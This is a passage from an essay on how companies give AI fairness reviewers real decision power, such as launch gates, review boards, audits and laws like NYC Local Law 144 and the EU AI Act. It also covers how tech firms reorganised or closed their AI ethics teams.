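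The team then submits its evidence: the error rate for each accent group, the number of callers tested, how it recruited them, and what it would take to close any gap. A missing result counts as a failure, because otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to skip the test.

The fairness lead checks each group's result against the limit set in the design review, which is three percentage points above the overall rate. The lead can approve the release, approve it with conditions or refuse it, and must answer within two working days so that the team can plan.

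If the product manager disagrees, a panel from engineering, customer service and legal hears both sides while the release stays on hold. Only the chief operating officer may overrule the panel. To do so, the officer has to write down the reason, the date of the next test and the name of the person who will close the gap.

The company keeps a record of the evidence, the decision, any dissent and the conditions. A new fairness lead can then see that the company launched with a 15% error rate for group B and promised to reduce it by June. The company can also count how often executives overrule a refusal. If they overrule nine refusals out of ten, the gate is in practice only advisory.

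Escalation can fail at its first step if it runs through an employee's own manager. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team reported seeing ethical concerns but having difficulty with communication between the team and the data scientist's managers. "More senior people are making the decisions," the data scientist told Rakova and colleagues. An escalation path should therefore let employees go around their manager.

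### A gap found ten days before launch

Suppose a tester finds ten days before launch that the voice system misunderstands 15% of the 2,000 callers in group B, although its overall error rate meets the target. New recordings would cut group B's rate to 5% but would take two months. Everyone in group B lives in one region, so the company could also launch on time everywhere else and keep human operators on that region's calls until the recordings are ready.

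| Time | Advisory reviewer | Launch gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days before launch | The tester reports the gap and the fairness lead confirms it | The tester reports the gap and the fairness lead confirms it |
| 8 days before | The lead recommends keeping human operators in the region | The lead refuses a launch in the region and approves it elsewhere |
| 7 days before | The product manager replies that the system meets its target and that accents can wait for the next version | The product manager objects, and the panel hears both sides |
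| 5 days before | The lead writes again and gets no answer | The panel upholds the refusal, and customer service schedules operators |
| Launch day | All 10,000 users get the system | 8,000 users get the system |
| 2 months after | Group B has had 300 misunderstood calls, and nobody has ordered recordings | Group B's error rate is 5%, and the region gets the system |

The evidence and the lead's opinion are the same in both cases, and the product manager says no a week before launch. If the reviewer is advisory, the release goes ahead, but if there is a gate, the refusal starts an appeal and the release in the region stays on hold until somebody settles it. Because the gate makes a hold the default, the product manager has to convince the panel, and the lead doesn't have to persuade the product manager before the deadline.

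If every user calls once during the two months the gate delays the launch, and a call to a human costs $5 more, the company spends an extra $10,000 to spare group B 300 misunderstood calls, or about $33 for each one. That may be cheap if people are calling about a blocked bank card, but expensive if they are asking about opening hours. The product manager could have chosen the same delay without a gate, but had little incentive to do so.

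A gate that checked only the average would not have helped. The chief operating officer could also have overruled the panel to please a large customer. Group B would then have had the same 300 misunderstood calls, though the company would have had a record of who accepted them and when the next test was due.

### How accessibility became a reason to stop a release

A participant in Madaio and colleagues' 2020 checklist study had seen a similar change in accessibility, the work of making products usable by disabled people. For a while, the participant said, teams would not delay a release over accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping". The company's accessibility checklist had made the requirements clear, the participant recalled, so it "didn't matter if it was one person" asking for a review. If the voice company had worked this way, the tester would not have needed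 to gather allies.

The account is encouraging, but it is one person's recollection and only a few sentences long. It does not cover how long the change took, who gained the authority to block a release, or whether the products became more accessible. The participant trusted formal processes in general, so may have been inclined to credit the checklist. Disability law could also have contributed to the change.

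Rakova and colleagues heard a more ambitious proposal at a workshop they ran at a machine-learning conference. Thirteen groups of four to six people discussed a fictional AI company with the problems that the researchers' interviewees had described most often. Several groups argued that a company should ask whether an AI system is appropriate at all before asking how to make it fair, and must stop work if it isn't. They wanted to give an absolute veto to people at many levels, including individual employees (through whistleblower protections), internal oversight committees, investors and board members.

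The participants had chosen to attend and had just heard the researchers present their early findings, so the proposal shows what interested people thought would help. Rakova and colleagues do not describe a company that has tried it.

Giving many people an absolute veto would probably block too many sound products. Suppose ten people can each stop a product, and each wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones. If their mistakes are independent, they will stop about 40% of sound products. A company could avoid this by letting many people pause a release until somebody with authority responds, while giving only a few the power to stop it permanently.

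### Review boards with and without the final say

Some organisations already have boards that review their algorithms. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profits. Eight described such a board. Five of the boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead, and the other three could only advise.

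| Sector | How the board decides | What it reviews | Who serves on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government | Cannot decide | Depends on the risk | Volunteers |
| Technology | Cannot decide | Documentation | Volunteers |
| Health | Cannot decide | What developers ask it to review | Volunteers |
| Health | Majority vote | Everything | Volunteers |
| Health | Unanimous vote | Documentation | Volunteers |
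| Health | Co-chairs decide | Everything | Staff, as part of their job |
| Finance (two boards) | Consensus | Everything, according to risk | Staff, as part of their job |

Four of the five boards with decision power reviewed every algorithm, and none of the three advisory boards did. All three boards whose members served as part of their job had decision power. With only eight boards, these patterns could be chance, or they could reflect the strict regulation of banks and hospitals, which were already used to formal approval. But it makes sense that boards with decision power would review every algorithm, since a board cannot approve or block a product it never sees.

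Hadley and colleagues found that enforcing responsibility was especially difficult where a board could not decide, and six of their 17 interviewees said enforcement was a challenge. Four interviewees worked at organisations where one person had the power to approve algorithms. This made decisions quick and responsibility clear, but interviewees worried about overwork, conflicts of interest, narrow expertise and the disruption when that person left. A veto that depends on one person can be as fragile as the advocacy it replaces. A company can reduce this risk by attaching the veto to a post and naming a deputy.

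Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards seemed to be the most actively used and most effective approach they studied, but their interviews only weakly support the claim about effectiveness. Boards that tracked their work used measures such as the number of reviews, approvals, registered tools and overdue findings, and one organisation treated the lack of public failures as a sign of success. No interviewee could give a clear threshold for success. Hadley and colleagues did not measure whether the algorithms treated groups more equally after review.

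### Recommendations that nobody carried out

Auditors examine AI systems and report faults but, like advisory reviewers, they often cannot require changes. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) surveyed 152 people involved in AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Eighty per cent of the auditors had recommended changes that the organisation did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about what they lacked, 28 said they needed a commitment from the organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 said they needed the power to require changes before release.

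The 80% figure is the share of auditors who had ever seen a recommendation ignored, not the share of recommendations that organisations ignored. An auditor who saw one of 50 recommendations ignored counts the same as an auditor whose recommendations were all ignored. Some of the recommendations may have been impractical or wrong, and the audits covered privacy, security and legal compliance as well as fairness.

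The survey suggests that access to information is not enough to ensure that anyone acts on an audit's findings. None of the 12 auditors who worked for the company they audited reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, while at least half of the outside auditors did. The sample is small, but these internal auditors appear to have been able to examine the systems properly.

No published study appears to compare how fairly AI systems perform in organisations with and without these decision rights. Hadley and colleagues asked about power but did not measure fairness, and Costanza-Chock and colleagues did not test whether auditors with more power got more of their recommendations carried out. A large company could run the comparison itself by measuring error rates by group in 40 products, adding a launch gate to 20 chosen at random, and measuring all 40 again a year later.

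### Microsoft's review system

Microsoft has published a detailed account of how it reviews AI systems. The company has an interest in appearing responsible, but the account shows how a large company can divide up decisions about whether to delay, change or stop a system.

The second version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) required product teams to write an impact assessment and get approval from designated reviewers before development began. Teams had to update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they added a new use, and before each new release stage. They also had to check whether their system fell under "Restricted Uses", which came with specific requirements, or "Sensitive Uses", which they had to report to the Office of Responsible AI. This central team's review could lead to further requirements.

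The Standard also had a goal for systems that might work less well for some groups. Teams had to identify the groups at risk, including people who belonged to more than one. They also had to write down any minimum performance level and the largest acceptable difference between groups. If a system missed these targets, the team had to reconsider its data and design and consult a lawyer about the trade-offs. It then had to document any "justifiable factors", such as background noise in speech recognition, and tell customers about the remaining gaps.

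Under this goal, missing the targets did not in itself block a release. A team could have released the voice system with a 15% error rate for group B if it had tried to reduce the gap, recorded the results and informed customers. Reviewers could still have objected when the team updated its impact assessment. The rule was stricter for two other goals, human oversight and making a system's output understandable. Teams that missed those targets had to work out a plan with the reviewers for managing the problem until they could fix it.

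Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, so these details may have changed. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a team must now request a Sensitive Use review if foreseeable use or misuse of its system could do any of three things:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare;
- cause serious physical or psychological injury;
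- restrict people's human rights.

Worse performance for some accents would probably qualify in a system that books urgent medical appointments, but probably not in one that answers questions about opening hours.

Microsoft teams have submitted more than 1,900 Sensitive Use cases since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week. Nearly 30% of the recent cases were systems built for particular customers. In the same 12 months, the company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, up from about 1,300 in 2024, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). To handle this volume, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then selects the requirements that apply. This saves time, but the requirements now depend on answers from people who want to launch the product. Microsoft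 says it has added quality checks.

Microsoft describes some of the results. Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went through a Sensitive Use review. Its developers made it get the user's permission before sending or changing anything, and made it refuse to assess individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics. Microsoft gave it a limited release in March 2026 and a general release in June. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, also went through a review. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it, and Microsoft first released it only to selected adults in the United States. The teams might have taken some of these steps without the reviews.

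Neither case study includes error rates by group. The 2025 report has an example closer to the voice system, in which Microsoft compared how well one of its speech models transcribed people of different ages and genders in several languages. Microsoft found "very minimal differences" but did not give the figures in the report.

Microsoft's account of its reviews also omits the number of releases that reviewers delayed or refused. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* that the company said it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Without a count, outsiders cannot tell whether most of the 1,900 cases were demanding examinations or routine approvals. Even with a count, a low refusal rate would be ambiguous, because teams may fix problems or drop weak proposals before a review.

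Other parts of Microsoft have firmer rules for stopping a system, and the 2022 fairness goal had no equivalent. Microsoft says it cannot go ahead with another firm's AI application if the planned use falls into a restricted category. The team behind a customer-service agent on its website runs automated tests and halts deployment if the agent fails them. In a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk from its most advanced models that it could not sufficiently reduce. That policy mainly covers threats to national security and public safety.

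Microsoft's senior executives oversee the whole system through a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. In describing the council, Microsoft does not specify whether a team can appeal to it against a reviewer's decision, or who has the final say. The company has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

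### Delay, avoidance and pressure on the reviewer

The most obvious drawback of a veto is delay. A finance employee whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed said a complex approval took between two weeks and a month. A health employee said the full process could take more than a year for tools used with electronic health records. Seven of the 17 interviewees said people saw responsible AI governance as losing money because it slowed development.

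Delay can also hurt the people a veto is supposed to protect. Suppose the voice system would replace an old phone menu that fails 20% of callers in both groups. If the company kept the old menu for everyone until it had closed the accent gap, 2,000 calls would fail instead of 700. Group B would have 400 failed calls instead of 300. A reviewer who looks only at the gap between groups would block a system that is better for both groups. The rules should require reviewers to compare a new system with whatever people would use in the meantime.

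Companies can keep delays short by matching the review to the risk. The same finance employee said that approval for a low-risk model could be almost instant. Companies can also review systems earlier. If the voice team had tested accents two months sooner, it could have made the recordings without moving the launch date. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed argued to their employers that it was much cheaper to deal with problems before launch than after.

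Teams may also avoid a review that could stop their system. They could describe a launch as a pilot, answer the screening questions optimistically or never test the system on the group they are worried about. An internal audit lead at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that companies did not want to investigate their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it. A veto could give teams more reason not to look for problems. A company can respond by treating missing results as failures, keeping a list of every system in use and checking a random sample of the teams' answers.

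Giving a fairness team more power can make people less willing to cooperate with it. The same audit lead said that "the safest place for us to live is in risk and compliance", but also the worst, because of how people felt about working with that department. An adviser whom engineers like may hear about a problem months before an inspector would. That is a good reason to offer teams informal help early on, but a gate is still needed, because the adviser in the voice example heard about the problem in time and still could not prevent the launch.

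The person with the veto will come under pressure. Refusing a launch may upset a manager who helps decide the reviewer's next promotion, and a volunteer on a review board has to keep working with the colleagues whose product they stopped. Reviewers can also be too cautious if they are blamed for bad launches but not for needless delays. A panel spreads the pressure across several people, and a separate reporting line keeps the product manager's boss from deciding the reviewer's pay. Counting both harmful approvals and unnecessary refusals would discourage reviewers from being too lenient or too cautious.

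These protections still depend on the people at the top, because a chief executive who can create a launch gate can usually waive it for an important product or abolish it. Having to give written reasons makes this more embarrassing, but only if someone whose opinion matters to the chief executive reads them.

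## Laws, customers and public pressure

A chief executive can waive an internal rule but has less control over a regulator, a large customer or a newspaper, so outside pressure can protect fairness work from people who would otherwise cut it. Outside pressure also often starts the work. The practitioners interviewed by Rakova and colleagues named disastrous press coverage as the most common reason for starting it.

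### From an argument to a budget and a post

Outside pressure gives advocates of fairness work an argument to use with their colleagues. Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that responsible AI could be treated as a "taboo topic" at work. Some got round this by asking in decision meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" ProPublica is an American investigative news organisation known for its 2016 report on racial bias in software that predicts reoffending. Advocates who ask this question don't have to defend a moral view, because they are asking executives to imagine defending the product in public.

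A company may fund fairness work if ignoring outside pressure would cost it money. Suppose the voice company's largest customer is a bank, which learns that the system misunderstands 15% of callers in group B. The bank says it will renew its $2 million annual contract only if no accent group's error rate is more than three percentage points above the overall rate. New recordings would cost $150,000, and the sales department now wants them as much as the fairness lead does. If the bank asks for the figures every year, the company has a reason to create a post for producing them.

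Deng and colleagues cite two recent studies in which teams gave more support to explainability, the work of making an AI system's decisions understandable, once customers visibly wanted it. Fairness is a harder case because the people a system fails are often not its customers. When an employer buys hiring software, for example, the applicants the software wrongly rejects have no contract with the vendor that they could cancel.

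A law can have this effect before it applies. Deng and colleagues found many studies in which the prospect of regulation led companies to write policies, set money aside and create responsible AI roles. The argument that regulation was coming worked especially well in companies that already had a legal and compliance department, where managers were used to paying to reduce legal risk. This evidence comes mostly from practitioners' own accounts. Companies were also getting bad press and hiring more AI staff at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to expected laws.

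Pressure can also lead organisations to adopt a policy without providing the support to carry it out. Studies found that organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it, and the testing stayed ad hoc.

### Why the support can fade

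Suppose the voice company's lawyers estimate a 10% chance each year of a $3 million penalty over accents. The expected cost is $300,000 a year, so a fairness lead who costs $200,000 looks like good value. Then the regulator loses half its staff, and the lawyers lower their estimate to 2%. The expected cost falls to $60,000, and the lead looks too expensive, although group B's error rate has not changed.

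Few companies are likely to do this calculation so explicitly, but a finance director looking for savings will reason similarly. Bad publicity may fade faster than legal risk, since a newspaper is unlikely to run the same story every year.

A company that acts only to reduce its own risk may also find it cheaper to hide a gap than to close it. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said that arguments from profit tended to produce superficial compliance. While the pressure is strong, the advocate's best chance is probably to turn it into something more permanent, such as a five-year contract clause or a test that runs automatically with every release.

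### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

The central figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

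Soon after the law took effect, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find these documents. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score a weight of 40%, and interviews and experience 30% each, needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and weights all three equally does not. Outsiders cannot see these weights, so they cannot tell a violation from an exemption, a situation that Wright and colleagues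 call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. That is suspiciously few, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

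Employers had a reason to keep bad results private. Wright and colleagues calculated that ignoring the law could in theory cost an employer $547,500 a year, at the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, while a discrimination case could cost much more. A company's lawyers might therefore consider it riskier to publish a ratio of 0.7 than to publish nothing. In that company, the law would have made it harder for an advocate to argue for measuring the gap.

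Even a reassuring ratio can be misleading if some applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose 20 more people apply in the example above without stating their sex, and the tool rejects them all. If all 20 are women, the women's ratio is really 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. If all are men, the two groups' rates are almost equal. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that missing data could often hide such a failure.

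Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted up to early November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. The law requires employers to repeat the audit, but without the earlier figures outsiders can't see whether a tool is improving.

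Enforcement was weak for at least the first two years. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 review. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, reports that most of the reviewers' test complaints to the city's helpline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had examined 32 companies and found little wrong, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations.

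The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative.

Its approach then changed. Mills (2026) reports in the trade news article *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the department began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has issued its first real fines, but gives no number or amount. In the client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, before the department contacts them.

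That advice could give a fairness lead the argument they had lacked during three years under the law. The law has not changed, though. The new pressure comes from a commissioner and a mayor who want to enforce it, and their successors may not want to.

### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over how it delivered housing advertisements, and the two sides settled within a week, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023). An advertiser chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms decide which of those people see the advertisement. The government alleged that the algorithms skewed this choice by sex and race, in breach of the Fair Housing Act.

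Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* gives as the maximum under the Act at the time. The sum was trivial for Meta, but the settlement also imposed a more demanding requirement to build a system that would bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets, which applied in stages. According to the Justice Department, the targets covered most housing advertisements. By the end of that year, the gap between the eligible audience and the people who saw the advertisement had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of these advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. For example, if women make up half of an advertisement's eligible audience but only 35% of the people who see it, the gap is 15 points and the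 advertisement misses the limit.

The consultancy Guidehouse checked the figures as an outside reviewer and issued its first two reports in June and October 2023. In one report, it describes examining how Meta sampled the eligible audience, estimated people's race, counted who saw the advertisements and calculated the gaps. Meta estimated race from surnames and home locations. It had described using this method in a November 2021 white paper, so it already had some of the expertise it needed when the government sued.

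| | Local Law 144 | Meta settlement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the duty | Employers whose tools are in scope, which they largely judge for themselves | Meta, by name |
| What they must do | Commission an audit, post a summary and notify candidates | Run a system that reduces the gaps |
| Required result | None | A gap of 10% or less for a set share of advertisements |
| Who checks | An auditor the employer hires, and the city, at first mainly after complaints | An outside reviewer, under court oversight |

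The settlement is the better model for changing what a system does, because Meta could not exempt itself or comply just by producing a document. It is also much harder to repeat, because a government can negotiate targets with one large company after an investigation but not with every employer in New York. The targets cover advertisements, not jobs or budgets for fairness work, so meeting them does not prove that this work became more secure inside Meta.

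Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, the targets and outside reviews no longer apply to Meta, though the Fair Housing Act still does. If Meta has kept the system running at the same standard, that would be good evidence that outside pressure can create lasting practices.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with how a company organises its work. Its main duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and assessing credit. The voice company's customer-service system would probably not count as high-risk, but a version that scored recorded job interviews probably would.

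Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system that includes procedures for testing before, during and after development, and an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the AI system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

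For the interview-scoring product, the voice company would therefore have to make someone responsible for checking whether the recordings covered different accents. The work would belong to a named part of the organisation even without an advocate there. But the Act does not set a maximum gap between groups, so how far the company would have to reduce a 15% error rate will depend on technical standards, regulators and courts.

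These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). A company that hired a fairness specialist for the August 2026 deadline now has 16 more months to comply, and may question whether it needs the specialist. It could use the time to build better tests, or give the specialist other work until 2027.

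### Federal retreat and state pressure in the United States

In the United States, much of the argument is about disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a group without good reason, even when nobody intended it. The doctrine matters for AI because when an AI system disadvantages a group, the effect is rarely intended.

The federal government is retreating from the disparate impact doctrine. On 9 June 2026, according to Mills, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Four years earlier, the department had sued Meta over its algorithms, though under a different law. In September, the attorneys general of 14 states replied that the doctrine remains valid under federal law and their own laws, and that they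 would keep enforcing it.

Private lawsuits continue too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that screening tools from Workday, a software company, discriminate by race, age and disability. Mills reports that a federal judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss most of the claims. The judge also held that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to jobs outside California if the conduct originated at Workday's operations in the state. The ruling does not establish that the tools discriminated, but it gives advocates at software suppliers an argument that New York's Local Law 144 does not, because that law places duties only on employers and employment agencies.

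California's regulators are also paying more attention to hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The strength of an advocate's legal argument therefore depends increasingly on where the company and its customers are. A supplier that sells one product nationwide may find it simplest to test to the strictest state's rules, while an employer that hires only in a state with weak rules may decide it can stop testing.

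### Symbolic compliance and the case for broad duties

Even a well-enforced law may lead to the symbolic compliance that some practitioners feared from checklists. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how this happened with American civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures, which human resources professionals promoted as good practice. Courts came to accept these structures as evidence that an employer had taken care, even where its treatment of workers had not improved. Employers with these structures then had less reason to go further.

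The voice company could benefit in the same way. If callers from group B sued, it could point to a fairness policy, a committee and four quarterly reports. A judge impressed by these might never ask why the error rate was 15% in all four reports.

The law professor Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy. Deng and colleagues think it may already be emerging in responsible AI, as companies add committees, roles and documents. They suggest that regulators rely less on exhaustive reporting and instead require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found.

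Under Edelman's account, such structures can still have real effects. Diversity committees and full-time diversity staff can also be symbolic, yet Kalev and colleagues found gains after employers introduced them.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who studied corporate privacy, took a more hopeful view of vague laws. As Rakova and colleagues summarise their work, a company with a broad duty has to rely on a professional's judgement of what the duty means, because it cannot simply follow a list of requirements. This gives the professional autonomy and power. The professional also needs support inside the company, including the board's attention and people with privacy expertise in each business unit. Bamberger and Mulligan relied heavily on interviews with leading privacy officers, who had probably gained more from this ambiguity than most of their peers.

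Both accounts begin with a vague law but differ over what the company's experts do with it. What the experts do probably depends largely on how the company judges them. If it rewards a fairness lead for avoiding lawsuits, good paperwork may be enough, but the lead has to reduce group B's error rate if a regulator or customer also checks it.

The effect of a vague law also depends on which part is vague. Local Law 144 specifies how to calculate an impact ratio but gives employers wide discretion over whether they need to calculate one. An expert can therefore help a reluctant employer most by finding a reason the law doesn't apply. Bamberger and Mulligan's argument applies better to a duty that a company cannot escape but has to interpret.

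Precise targets can also leave out groups that the law protects. The Meta settlement set targets for sex and for estimated race or ethnicity, but not for families with children, whom the Fair Housing Act also protects. The targets therefore gave Meta's engineers no reason to check whether those families saw fewer housing advertisements.

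## What happened to teams when companies reorganised

Between 2020 and 2026, several of the largest technology companies closed, split or moved teams that worked on fairness. These changes are a rough test of whether having a team is enough to make the work last.

The test is rough because the press is more likely to report a closure than a team carrying on as usual. Nobody has published a count of all such teams, so these cases cannot give a survival rate. Most of the teams worked on responsible AI in general, and fairness was only part of their job. Much of the detail comes from former or unhappy employees, and most of the rest from companies defending their decisions.

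### Google's Ethical AI group

Alex Hanna, a researcher in Google's Ethical AI group, says in Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* that the group started because Margaret Mitchell pushed for it. Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and worked on making its products fairer. The group formed in 2017, when two colleagues asked her to become their manager, and Timnit Gebru became its co-leader in 2018.

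The two leaders reported to a research manager, Samy Bengio, according to Fortune's *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted* (2021). Their group did research and advised other teams, which followed some of its advice and resisted the rest. Mitchell recalled having to bring in people two levels above her before colleagues took the group's points seriously. In spring 2020, Gebru wanted to study whether pedestrians' skin tone affected how well self-driving cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, detected them. Meetings and legal questions held up the study for months.

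Gebru left in December 2020, after an executive told her to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. In February 2021, Google put the group and several other fairness teams under Marian Croak, a vice-president who would report to the head of AI, Jeff Dean (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Google fired Mitchell the next day and said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. Bengio, who had lost part of his job in the reorganisation, resigned in April.

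On paper, the work now had more support. Google said in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* that it had merged dozens of teams to coordinate them better. Croak announced that her team would double to 200 researchers, according to Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*.

A year later, Google would not say how much the staff or budget had grown. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Croak said that her teams and the company's investment were still growing, but Hanna, who had left by then, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Blake Lemoine, an engineer under Croak, said that divisions such as Search and Ads did not have to ask her organisation for reviews. YouTube and Safe Search, which hear from users when something goes wrong, did ask, but he considered them exceptions.

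Google kept the group and gave it a more senior leader, but the group lost both its previous leaders, their manager and some of its researchers. It still had to persuade other teams to listen.

### Closures at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft

Meta's Responsible Innovation team had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists. Margaret Stewart, a vice-president, set it up in 2018 to help product teams find and deal with potential harms to society. Meta closed the team in September 2022 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). The company had recently announced its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive had said teams would shrink.

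Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and would reassign most of its members, but it did not guarantee all of them a job. According to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023), Meta said the following March that most were still at the company and worked directly with product teams. Meta also kept a separate Responsible AI unit, which it had spread more widely among its product groups. Neither Taylor nor Bove mentions the closed team having any power to delay a product, so it was probably advisory.

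Twitter closed its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive. Joan Deitchman, an engineering manager on the team, wrote that it had studied which content Twitter's algorithms amplified and had built tools for ethical AI. "All that is gone," she added, in a message quoted in AI in Business' *Update on AI Ethics*. These accounts do not include the team's size, its reporting line or an explanation from Twitter, which no longer had an active press office and was laying off thousands of people.

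In the weeks before Musk took over Twitter, the team expected to be closed and rushed to publish months of research. Outsiders could still read the findings, but nobody left at Twitter had the job of acting on them.

At Microsoft, the Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles. It belonged to Microsoft's AI organisation and had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. One of its tools was a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might cause harm. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, but according to a former employee in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, people would read its principles and not know how they applied.

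In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of the team elsewhere in the company and left about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's top executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider the cuts, he refused, but said the team would not disappear, because it was "evolving" towards doing more of the work inside product teams. Five months later, Microsoft closed the rest of the team during layoffs of about 10,000 people.

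Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and said its overall investment in responsibility work was increasing. It told Bove that "hundreds" of its employees worked on AI ethics. That number is hard to compare with the 30 people on the old team, because it may include people who spend only a few hours a month on it.

Bove also reports that Amazon laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service, in the same month. Google, Meta and Microsoft told Bove that responsible AI remained important to them.

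### Google splits its reviewers and researchers

Google also had a Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed products against the company's AI Principles. Jen Gennai founded the team in 2018, and Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* lists fairness among the team's responsibilities. The team included a group called ProFair, short for "product fairness", which tested AI products for bias. By the end of 2022, 423 trained volunteers supplemented its work.

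That year, Google moved the whole team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) calls the move "a milestone moment" that reflected its maturing governance. Google's *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update* (2023) reports that the number of reviews more than doubled in 2023, to over 500.

The team's authority is harder to establish. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that most product teams did not have to consult it, and Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says a team "can request" a review before launch. Yet the 2023 update states that Google reviewed all generative AI projects. Both accounts could be true if reviews were compulsory for generative AI and optional for most other products.

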